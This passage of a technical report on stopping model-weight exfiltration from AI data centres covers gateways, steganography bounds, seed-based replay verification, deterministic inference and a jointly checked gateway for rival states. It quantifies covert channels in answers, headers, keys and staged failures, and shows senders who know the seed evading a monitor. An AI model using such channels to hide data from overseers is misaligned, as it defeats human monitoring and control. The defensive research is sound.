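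Short windows can waste more bandwidth, because each customer needs the same number of slots in every window:

| Window | Average delay | Slots per customer | Slots filled with dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10 ms | 1 | 67% |
| 25 ms | 25 ms | 1 | 17% |
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 4 | 17% |

A 25 ms window wastes as little as a 100 ms one and delivers the text more smoothly. A 30 ms window would match the model's speed exactly and waste nothing, but the gateway could not catch up if tokens accumulated.

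The delay matters more for AI agents, which may exchange many short messages with outside tools and must wait for each reply. If an agent makes 1,000 such calls and the gateway uses 100 ms windows in both directions, the windows add 200 seconds in total. If the model also writes 100 tokens before each call, the writing alone takes 50 minutes, so the job takes at most about 7% longer.

Holding each answer until it is complete, in case the customer is an accomplice, would be a far greater inconvenience than the buffer.

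### Dummy traffic at the example facility

The facility's peak traffic is 640 Gbit/s in text wrappers or 6.8 Gbit/s as bare token numbers. If the links always run at the peak rate, dummies make up the difference between that rate and actual demand:

| Average demand | Dummies with text wrappers | Dummies with bare tokens | Total traffic compared with demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of peak | 320 Gbit/s | 3.4 Gbit/s | 2 times |
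| A tenth of peak | 576 Gbit/s | 6.1 Gbit/s | 10 times |

With text wrappers, dummy traffic amounts to about 3.5 petabytes a day when demand is at half its peak and 6.2 petabytes when it is at a tenth. The gateway generates this traffic, so it uses no GPU time. On a dedicated line, the operator has to pay for peak capacity anyway, and filling it costs little more. A supplier that charges by volume would bill for twice the real traffic at half of peak demand and ten times the real traffic at a tenth.

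Removing the wrappers saves far more data than the dummies add. When demand is a tenth of its peak, a constant stream of bare tokens at the peak rate carries about a tenth as much data as the wrapped answers would without any dummies. Packet headers add little to this if each packet carries many tokens.

The operator can reduce the waste further by setting a timetable of link speeds in advance. If demand is at its peak for eight hours a day and at a quarter of the peak for the other 16, it averages half the peak. A link that follows the same pattern would need no dummy traffic. Real demand is less predictable, so the operator needs some spare capacity, and customers have to wait whenever demand exceeds the scheduled speed.

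### Traffic among accelerators

The same treatment is much harder to apply to training. A block of 256 accelerators can exchange about 100 terabits per second internally. Handling all of that traffic would take about 1,000 100-gigabit gateways, or about four per accelerator, and the facility has nearly 800 blocks.

Delay is an even greater obstacle, because the accelerators often cannot continue until they receive one another's results. If a training step takes five seconds and includes 400 exchanges, each of which must finish before the next calculation starts, adding 10 ms to each exchange lengthens the step by four seconds, or 80%. Adding 100 ms lengthens it by 40 seconds, so training takes nine times as long.

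The gateway would also have to hide which accelerators communicate with each other, since a hostile program could signal through its choice of partner. The simplest fixed schedule gives every pair an equal share of the network. If each of the 256 accelerators divides a 400 Gbit/s fiber among 255 partners, each partner gets about 1.6 Gbit/s. This works well when every accelerator sends equal amounts of data to all the others. But if each accelerator sends most of its data to one partner, the exchange could take up to 255 times as long as it would with the full fiber.

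Training repeats much the same exchanges at every step, so engineers could in principle write a timetable for one job and waste far less. They would need a new timetable whenever the job changed, and an inspector would have to make sure the prover was not using those changes as a signal. None of the four systems' designers tested training traffic.

Cleaning packet headers inside the facility is more realistic than re-timing packets. NetWarden's switch adds at most about 100 nanoseconds per packet, so one pass through it in each of the 400 exchanges would add at most about 40 microseconds to a five-second step. At 3.2 terabits per second, 32 such switches could handle a block's traffic, although engineers would have to write new rules for the protocols that accelerators use. A hostile sender could still signal through the timing and order of packets, so the defender would have to keep the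 fibers that carry them inside a sealed enclosure.

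## Limiting what model outputs can carry

Once the gateway cleans the headers and fixes the timing, the sender's best remaining channel is the text of the answers. Unlike a header field, an answer has no specification defining which parts the gateway can safely overwrite. Customers use the service because they cannot predict its answers, and a hostile program can hide a message in anything unpredictable.

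The crudest way to leak the weights would be to send them as a stream of arbitrary tokens. At 17 bits per token, the example facility could send 1 TB in 20 minutes, but the text would be gibberish, and a filter could catch it by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. A more careful sender would write plausible answers and hide the weights in the variation that ordinary answers already have. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025), methods of hiding messages in a language model's text can carry almost as many bits as the text's entropy, the information that even perfect compression cannot remove. If the entropy is 1 bit per token, the facility could leak 400 Mbit/s this way, or 1 TB in 5.6 hours.

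### Filters that judge the text alone

A better filter would not solve this problem. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proves that if one-way functions exist, two parties who share a secret key can hide messages in any sufficiently unpredictable channel, and no filter with realistic computing power can distinguish these messages from ordinary ones. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them.

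The sender in their proof takes ordinary messages from the honest source and selects the ones that match the secret under a rule that depends on the key. The selection looks random to anyone without the key.

The theorem also makes three assumptions about the channel and the people using it:

- The channel always offers a real choice. Hopper and colleagues divide it into blocks, such as a few sentences of text, and require every possible block to have a probability below one half.
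- The sender can draw as many ordinary messages as needed, each independent of the others. The researchers call this the weakest point of their method, because a human writer may not be able to do it. A language model can do it on demand.
- The warden may know how likely every ordinary message is, but does not know the key.

An AI facility can easily meet all three. A filter that checks only the text will then flag answers with hidden messages about as often as honest answers. If it flags 1% of honest answers, it will catch about 1% of those with hidden messages, and making it stricter raises both rates.

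The method in the proof is slow because it hides at most one bit in each block. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) showed in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that if the sender can only draw samples, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden in each message. Hiding 10 bits might take about a thousand samples, and 20 bits about a million. This limit does little to protect a defender, because a program that runs the model can read the probability of every token instead of relying on samples.

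### Altering the text

A second model at the gateway could act as an active warden and paraphrase every answer, as the postal censor did with the telegram. But it could not safely reword computer code, figures or names. It would also preserve any signal in the meaning, such as which of several examples an answer uses. Suppose the sender can still choose among 1,000 meanings for each 500-token answer, so that each answer carries about 10 bits. The example facility writes 800,000 such answers per second, so it could leak 8 Mbit/s, or 1 TB in 12 days.

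Paraphrasing also takes a lot of compute, because a second model has to rewrite every answer. The defender must trust that model completely, since a hostile paraphraser could hide messages of its own.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether a warden can block hidden messages. Hopper and colleagues also proved that hidden messages can survive a warden who may alter the text only to a limited extent. *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, which analyzes a similar contest, identifies cases in which the sender can make a message perfectly undetectable without losing any capacity. However, Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that when the sender and receiver have no secret key, the number of errors needed to ruin the message grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. If 100 changes are enough for a text of 10,000 words, about 1,000 are enough for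 a million words, so the share of words the warden must change falls from 1% to 0.1%. But a prover could install a key before the inspectors arrive, in which case this result would not apply.

None of these measures work on encrypted answers, because the gateway cannot tell them from encrypted pieces of the weights. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that if text reaches the gateway encrypted, the prover and verifier should generate the keys jointly so that the prover cannot hide a message in the keys.

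### Replay verification step by step

The theorem requires the sender to have a choice. Replay verification removes most of that choice by fixing the random numbers that a model uses to pick its words.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method called Gumbel-Max sampling, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same random numbers. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

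| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| fast | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| rapid | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

All three words would look natural to a reader. But with this seed the model has to write "fast", so if the customer received "quick", something went wrong.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The server that passes answers to customers logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and software. The verifier also needs the sampling settings.
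2. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random. Nobody who might be helping the sender can predict which ones.
3. The verification server runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position at once.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the model should have picked at each position.
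5. It flags tokens that the declared model would not plausibly have picked, and the security team investigates.

In step 3, the server reads the answer that the customer received instead of writing its own. If it wrote its own, the first difference would change everything after it, and the two answers would no longer be comparable. Reading is also about three to five times as efficient as writing. Checking every answer from the example facility would occupy roughly 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs, but checking 1% of the answers would occupy 400 to 670.

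The log must be complete and impossible to alter afterwards, which hash commitments can help ensure. The sender must also have no influence over the seed. Otherwise it could try different seeds until honest sampling produced a useful word, and replay would not detect this. For the same reason, customers should not be able to set the seed, and the operator should limit how often the software may restart an answer. The verification server needs its own outbound limit, but it has to send little more than its verdicts.

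Replay confirms only that the declared model wrote the text. If a prover has trained the model to hide messages, replay will reproduce them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* excludes this case, and an inspector would have to examine the model separately. A prover could also put secret data in the logged prompt and have the model repeat it, so the log should contain the prompt as it arrived through the gateway.

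### How closely honest runs agree

Even with the same seed, two honest runs do not always match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Differences like this slightly change the model's scores. When two tokens have nearly equal totals, that can change which one is chosen.

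*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. It scores each token by the gap between its total and the winner's. In the example above, "quick" has a gap of 0.4 and "rapid" a gap of 1.6. Rounding could plausibly explain a tiny gap but not a large one.

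The test is meant mainly to catch companies that serve a degraded version of a model. After 300 tokens, it almost perfectly distinguished a model stored at 4 bits per weight from the original. The experiments also support using the seed. When the researchers adjusted the randomness of a degraded model until its text was, on average, as surprising as the original's, a test based on surprise did little better than guessing, but the seed-based test stayed accurate. The seed-based test was weaker when the verifier used a different type of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the extra rounding differences then hid the smallest deviations.

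Much of the variation comes from how a company runs its model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5% of positions. Answers from a Llama model on their own machine branched at 0.2%.

Instead of replaying the computation, the verifier could check a cryptographic proof that it was correct, but this is far from practical. Karvonen and colleagues report that one recent system takes 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

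### A reduction of at least 200 times

To limit hidden messages, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly have produced it. Any other token is suspicious if the model ranks it among its top few choices and dangerous if the model ranks it lower. The researchers assume the worst case, in which a sender can use every token the verifier would accept. A position where the verifier would accept *n* tokens can therefore carry log₂ *n* bits. With a cutoff at the top eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

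The tests covered four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a sender could use less than 0.5% of the maximum capacity. At that rate, sending out a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻² for this result, or one honest token in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or one in 10,000. Cankaya and colleagues use the lower figure. Even at that rate, checking all of the example facility's output would produce 40,000 false alarms per second, so staff could not investigate each flagged token.

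The factor of 200 also overstates how much replay helps against a careful sender. It assumes that without replay the sender could choose any token, which would leak about 17 bits per token but produce gibberish. A sender who has to write plausible text can leak no more than the entropy of that text, even without replay. If that entropy is 1 bit per token, replay reduces the leak by a factor of about 12.

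### The remaining 40 megabits per second

Cankaya and colleagues applied this result to the example facility. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 17 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.085 bits. They round this up to 0.1:

0.1 bits per token × 400 million tokens per second = 40 Mbit/s

At that rate, the 1 TB of weights leaves in 2.3 days. Without the rounding, the rate is 34 Mbit/s and the transfer takes 2.7 days.

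The calculation assumes that all 200,000 GPUs run at full speed for outside customers, that the sender controls every answer, and that accomplices can collect them all. It also assumes that the sender can use every choice the verifier leaves open, and that the result for one 30-billion-parameter model holds for whatever the facility runs. A thief who controlled 1% of the machines would need about eight months. A prover could control all the machines but would still need enough accomplices among the customers.

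Even so, 40 Mbit/s is 16,000 times the prudent budget of 2.5 kbit/s for a 1 TB model. To meet that budget, the defender would have to limit the sender to one bit per 160,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues conclude that this channel is orders of magnitude larger than all the others their gateway leaves.

Keeping the seed secret from the receiver would reduce the leak. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use a simplified model in which about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have only one. In this model, the limit falls to about 0.02 bits per token if the receiver cannot regenerate the random numbers and the sender has little time to search for useful answers. At that limit, the example facility would leak 8 Mbit/s. The researchers caution that an accomplice might find prompts that produce more positions with two acceptable tokens.

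### Combining weak evidence

A patient sender can stay within the normal range on every token and still produce too many odd ones overall. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built a monitor that accumulates evidence across answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch with a gap above some threshold. It then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after every answer by

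1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ sets the size of the bet.

Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 2. A mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a sender causes mismatches in half the answers, the score typically passes 200 after about 13 answers.

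The real monitor averages seven such scores with different thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. It has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same as during calibration.

The monitor caught every sender who did not know the random numbers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Those senders were hiding 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. A sender who knows the random numbers can confine the changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur, and is much harder to catch:

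| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Highest rate tested, bits per token | Caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The researchers suspect that small rounding differences can change which parts a token uses, but four models are too few to confirm this. At 0.030 bits per token, the example facility would leak about 12 Mbit/s, or 1 TB in under eight days. A working attack achieved this rate without detection, so the estimate of 40 Mbit/s is pessimistic by perhaps a factor of three.

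The researchers also tested an alarm that goes off at the first token in the "dangerous" class. It missed every sender who did not know the random numbers, because those senders used only highly ranked tokens. It also went off for nearly all honest traffic, because honest sampling occasionally picks a low-ranked token. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues had left open how to combine flagged tokens, so this tests only one simple rule, not their whole approach.

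A large operator should be able to improve on these results. The monitor estimated normal rates from only 125 honest answers, so its estimates had to be very conservative. The example facility writes 800,000 answers per second and could calibrate the monitor on millions. But more data would not expose a sender whose changes perfectly imitate honest rounding errors, so the lasting solution is to eliminate those errors.

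### Making inference exactly reproducible

Rounding would have the same effect on every run if the machine always added numbers in the same order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order changes. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The answer to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

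The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software always picking the highest-scoring token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

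With the first version, a test that normally took 26 seconds took 55. An improved version took 42, about 60% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the SGLang version's overhead at about 34%. To make up for that with more hardware, the example facility would need almost 70,000 extra GPUs.

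Newer systems appear to add much less overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of the same name, describes fully reproducible kernels with "minimal performance overhead". Its two kernels for generating text add numbers in the same order. *Detent* (November 2026) describes a way to make standard serving software reproducible across several GPUs at close to normal speed. The method prevents any information about the batch from influencing which kernel the software selects. Another project, LLM-42, generates text the fast way, recomputes it in a fixed order and redoes any tokens that differ. Its overhead grows with the share of traffic that must be reproducible, and in a sealed facility all traffic must be.

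These methods all depend on a fixed hardware and software environment. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines batch invariance as getting the same output, to the last bit, within one such environment, whatever the size of the batch, its other contents and the input's position in it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows experimentally that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change the answers. An operator guarding weights can replay answers on identical machines, but an inspector would need the same type of machine as the prover, which may mean relying on hardware that the prover's side designed. Cankaya and colleagues suggest either isolating such hardware so that the inspector does not need to trust it, or emulating its arithmetic in software. No one has yet done the second for a complete system that serves a large model.

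Speculative decoding further complicates replay. A small model proposes several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, which often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. Some versions accept a proposed token only if the large model would have picked the same one, which suits replay. Others accept any sufficiently likely token, which gives the sender more choice. Neither of the 2025 studies tested replay with speculative decoding, and an operator who had to give it up could lose more speed than by switching to reproducible kernels.

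With exact replay, a single wrong token reveals either tampering or a fault. Suppose the verifier checks 1% of answers and a sender hides 1 bit per token in 500-token answers. After 460 altered answers, the sender has a 99% chance of having been caught and has leaked about 29 kilobytes. That is a tiny fraction of the weights but enough for a key or a written report. To prevent even that, a defender has to check every answer before releasing it.

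### Picking tokens at the gateway

The gateway could also pick the tokens. In Cankaya and colleagues' outline, the accelerators send it the scores of about 50 leading candidates. The gateway adds just enough noise to hide rounding differences, picks a token and returns that token's number. The sender would no longer have the random numbers in advance, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor quickly detected senders without that information.

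The model cannot start its next token until it has the last one, so every token must make this round trip. Cankaya and colleagues expect the trip to add microseconds to a step of about 30 milliseconds, or less than 0.02%. The gateway would have to pick each token before re-timing, because waiting for re-timing would add an average of 10 milliseconds per token and make each step a third longer. The scores take about 200 bytes per token, so the example facility would send 640 Gbit/s of them to its gateways.

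Even if the gateway picks the tokens, the verifier still has to check the scores by replay, because a hostile machine can send false scores that make one token almost certain to be picked. Nobody has yet measured how much noise the method needs or how much that noise would harm the answers.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler change: having the server break near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would narrow the sender's choice, though rounding could still affect whether two tokens count as tied.

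### Removing fields that nobody can check

Replay can check only what a verifier can recompute, which excludes measurements such as temperature. If every GPU in the example facility reported its temperature once a second, with enough digits to carry 10 unverifiable bits, the reports could together leak 2 Mbit/s, or 1 TB in 46 days. Coarse readings sent on a fixed schedule would leak almost nothing, like the status codes used for logs.

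Labels attached to answers can also leak data. If a machine inside the boundary chose a random 128-bit identifier for each answer, the facility could leak 102 Mbit/s, more than twice the estimate for the text. A server outside the boundary should create identifiers and timestamps instead. The service should also not send out the model's exact probabilities, because their last digits vary with rounding.

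Cankaya and colleagues leave these fields to the agreement's rules. Their gateway keeps a fingerprint of all content it passes, so an inspector can later check whether the facility sent more unverifiable data than the rules allow.

### Pretended failures

A sender can also communicate by choosing where to cut an answer off. Machines sometimes break down, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular interruption was deliberate. If an answer may be up to 8,000 tokens long, the stopping point carries log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits.

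Cankaya and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 training records to estimate how many failures a prover could plausibly blame on hardware. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a facility with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. At 13 bits each, these failures could carry about 1.2 kbit per day. A 256-bit key would take about five hours to leak, and 1 TB of weights would take over 17 million years.

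This estimate counts one interrupted answer per hardware failure, but a prover could also blame interruptions on software. If customers tolerated one interrupted answer in 10,000, the example facility could interrupt 80 answers every second. With 500-token answers, each stopping point would carry about 9 bits, or 720 bits per second in total. The choice of which answers to interrupt could carry more, if accomplices received enough of the answers. The defender therefore needs a firm limit on interrupted answers as well as on hardware failures.

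Cankaya and colleagues suggest watching for suspicious failure rates. The gateway could also interrupt some answers at random, so that an accomplice could not tell real signals from false ones. Reproducible inference is a less disruptive remedy. A second machine can recreate the same answer from the same prompt and seed, so it can finish any answer the first one left incomplete, and the customer sees at most a delay.

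### Why incoming prompts stay unconstrained

None of these defenses limits what customers can send in. A verifier can recompute an answer from the model, prompt and seed that produced it, but people write prompts freely, so the verifier has nothing to recompute them from. Customers also upload images and other files, which can hide even more data. A gateway could paraphrase prompts, but it might change what the customer asked for. Cankaya and colleagues leave that to future research.

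They accept this gap because their gateway is meant to keep results from getting out. A secret computation that receives all the instructions it needs may still be of little use if its results cannot get out. An operator guarding model weights is in a similar position, since incoming data does not carry the weights out.

Incoming messages can still make the outgoing channel more effective. An accomplice can send in a fresh secret key, confirm which parts of a file have arrived so that the sender doesn't repeat them, or choose prompts whose answers contain many near-ties. Such prompts would also differ from the traffic the operator used to calibrate the monitor, so its guarantee about false alarms might no longer hold. The operator can reduce these risks by verifying heavy users' identities and limiting how much each can send. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also recommend that no message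 leave without a matching request, so that a machine inside cannot start a conversation.

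## Building a gateway that two rivals can both check

When the prover and verifier are rival states, the gateway itself could leak data. For each new connection, it writes a random source port and initial sequence number, which together hold about 47 bits. If the prover supplied those numbers, it could replace them with encrypted results, which look just as random. At 1,000 connections per second, that would leak 47 kbit/s, almost 19 times the prudent budget of 2.5 kbit/s for a 1 TB model. If the verifier supplied the numbers, the gateway could send out the prover's secrets in the same way, and a 256-bit key would fit into six connections.

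A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya considers one nearly impossible between rival states. Researchers have built hardware backdoors by changing only a chip's doping, the trace impurities that determine how its transistors behave. These backdoors add no circuitry and are very hard to find, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

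The Secure Gateway Device, a design Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026, uses processors supplied by each side instead of a shared chip. Each side receives a copy of everything the other side's processors send.

### One answer's path through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues place the gateway just behind the front-end server that decrypts customers' requests, so the gateway handles readable text in both directions. The front-end server encrypts the answers before they leave. It can safely choose its own keys because the gateway cleans everything the accelerators send to it.

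An outgoing answer passes through the gateway as follows:

1. Before the packet arrives, the prover and verifier jointly generate a supply of random numbers.
2. The active warden, the part of the gateway that scrubs headers, overwrites the port, sequence number and other free fields with numbers from this supply.
3. The warden holds the packet in a buffer and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. The verifier's hash processor computes one hash from the payloads of a group of packets, while the packets continue toward the customer.
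5. A re-timing device that belongs to the prover receives the hash and sends it out again with its own laser, on its own schedule.
6. The hash travels to the verifier over a dedicated fiber, and the prover receives a copy.

Step 5 is necessary because the hash processor belongs to the verifier but handles the prover's readable data. Without this step, the processor could signal through the timing of the hashes or the properties of the light. The order of the hashes could also carry a message, so it has to match the order of the original traffic. Timestamps could hide data too, so the gateway sends none, and each side records when each hash arrives.

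The hashes cover only the payloads. If they also covered the headers, the prover would have to store every header to reproduce the hashes later, and operators do not normally keep headers for long.

In Cankaya's note on network taps, the warden belongs to the verifier, so the prover needs a way to check that it does not alter the answers. Each part of the gateway has an observer from the other side:

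| Part | Owner | What the other side sees | Cheating this would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Verifier | Traffic before and after the warden | Altered content, or header values that do not match the joint random numbers |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Every hash | Secrets sent in place of hashes |
| Re-timing device for hashes | Prover | The device's output | Missing or altered hashes |

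### Generating random numbers together

The two sides produce the random numbers with a coin-flip protocol. Suppose they need a four-bit number:

1. The prover secretly picks 1011, and the verifier secretly picks 0110.
2. Each side sends the other a commitment, which is a hash of its number combined with a long random string. The hash fixes the choice without revealing it. Without the string, the other side could hash all 16 possible numbers and see which one matched.
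3. Once both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its number and string, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. Both sides combine the numbers with an operation called XOR, which gives 0 where two digits match and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101.

Commitments make the result random as long as at least one side picks at random. Without them, whoever went second could dictate the result. For example, a prover who had seen 0110 and wanted the gateway to write 0001 would pick 0111.

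The side that reveals last still learns the result first, and could fake a fault to get a new draw. But choosing between two draws conveys only one bit, and frequent faults would look suspicious.

The devices prepare the numbers in bulk, so packets do not have to wait for them. The warden must use the numbers in order, because otherwise it could send a message by choosing among them. Both sides know the list, so both can check the warden's work.

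If the warden uses the numbers in order, the prover could give the list to an accomplice and leak data through the order in which connections open. Suppose ten connections open within one re-timing window and the warden assigns each a number as it arrives. The accomplice could work out the order of arrival from the numbers, even after the warden had rearranged the packets. Ten connections can arrive in 10! orders, enough to carry about 22 bits. The warden should therefore put the connections into its own order before assigning the numbers.

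### Watching through glass

Passive optical splitters make the copies. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibers together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. A splitter contains no electronics that either side could secretly exploit, and Cankaya expects that inspectors could check one with a microscope. If that is not enough, staff could swap out a splitter at short notice and take it to a laboratory. Optical isolators, which pass light in only one direction, keep the observer from sending anything back.

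Each side therefore has to trust only its own processors and some simple glass parts that both can inspect. The prover can recompute every hash from its own copy of the traffic, and any mismatch exposes a fault or a trick.

Observation detects a leak only after it has happened. A false hash can carry 256 bits, enough for the verifier's processor to send out an entire encryption key before the prover noticed. To prevent this, the prover's re-timing device should hold each hash until the prover has recomputed it. Even a blocked hash can leak information, because the processor can produce a wrong one on purpose. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults. The leak is larger if the verifier can tell which hash failed, because a choice among a million hashes carries about 20 bits.

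Conversely, the verifier worries that the prover might block genuine hashes. The hash processor would detect this, but it can reach the verifier only through the prover's device. If hashes are due at fixed intervals, the verifier will at least notice that some are missing. Cankaya leaves open what kind of alarm channel would be secure enough for disputes between the two sides' processors.

### Demanding the records later

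Each hash commits the prover to one version of the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The answer to one prompt is 120 tokens long, and the answer to the next is 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and tokens 1 to 30 of the second. The second hash covers tokens 31 to 70 of the second answer and whatever follows. The prover keeps a table of which answers belong to which hash.

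Months later, the verifier can pick the first hash at random and demand the records behind it. The prover sends the two prompts, their answers and the model's settings to an isolated verification cluster. The cluster replays the computation, rebuilds the 150 payloads and hashes them. If the result matches the stored hash, the prover has produced the genuine record. The cluster tells the verifier whether the hashes match without revealing the prompts or answers.

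The size of the group is a compromise between how many hashes the verifier stores and how much work it replays for each check. Hashing every packet separately lets the verifier check a single token, but it then has to store an enormous number of hashes. One hash per month would take almost no storage, but any check would mean replaying a month of work.

Both sides need to trust the verification cluster, because it handles the prover's secrets and the verifier relies on its machines. Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the cluster only if all the sets agree. A missing record, or one that does not match its hash, counts as a failed check. If the replay gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the settings or a machine may have malfunctioned, so someone has to investigate.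 Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from this cluster could matter, but the cluster might fill only three racks, which makes it practical to guard strictly.

Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the cluster. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,000 spot checks would take one GPU about 28 days. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an accelerator's exact rounding errors for a large model.

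Cankaya and colleagues also argue that enough successful checks would show that the prover had no spare computing time for hidden work. That follows only if the verifier knows how much computing power the facility has and how much of it the declared work used, and the hashes alone don't establish either.

### Guessing short answers

A verifier who cannot reverse a hash could still hash likely answers and look for matches. If each hash covers a single token in a standard wrapper, there are only about 200,000 possibilities, so a lookup table would reveal every answer.

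Cankaya and colleagues calculate how many tokens a hash needs to cover to prevent this. They assume an attacker with a chip as fast as those used for mining Bitcoin, which compute 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the longest sequence the attacker could fully search is

log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens

A thousand such chips would raise this only to 4.5 tokens. But real text is more predictable than random tokens. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each position, one chip could search sequences of about 7 tokens. The researchers therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens in each wrapper, or computing each hash over more packets, such as 100.

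Ten tokens is probably too few, because an attacker with a good language model would try the most likely texts first. If the text carries about 1 bit of information per token, as some compression experiments suggest, an attacker who knew the context could find a typical ten-token passage in around a thousand guesses. One chip could find a passage of about 69 tokens with a month of hashing. A group of 100 tokens would take the same chip around 200 million years, although a stock phrase, such as a standard refusal, would be easy to guess at any length.

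The timestamps and identifiers in today's wrappers make guessing harder, but a sealed facility should remove them because they can hide data. A better remedy is for the prover to add a secret random string to each group before hashing and store the string with the record, as in the coin flips. The prover can choose this string freely because the hashes go only to the verifier, not to any accomplice.

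### Encryption keys as a hidden channel

If traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the gateway, the prover has to keep the keys and hand them to the verification cluster after the session ends. A prover who can choose those keys freely can hide messages in them. If machines inside the data center opened 1,000 encrypted sessions per second and hid 256 bits in each key, an accomplice at the other end who learned the keys would receive 256 kbit/s, or 1 TB in about a year.

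Deriving the keys from a fixed rule would remove the choice but could make them predictable to an attacker. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them in advance by coin flip instead, like the header numbers. The verifier's number generator would then hold the keys to the prover's traffic, so the prover would have to confine the generator as tightly as the hash processor.

Some processors create and store encryption keys in protected hardware that even the operator cannot read, so nobody could decrypt the records for a later check. According to Cankaya, the operator would have to turn off this encryption on the monitored links, or the gateway would have to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which is more complicated and slower.

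### Storage and hardware costs

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needs of a facility with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. They assumed the least efficient case, in which every token has its own 200-byte wrapper, its own packet and its own hash. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes, and the prover would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of records. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the prover's drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

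More efficient formats would be far cheaper at the same price per drive:

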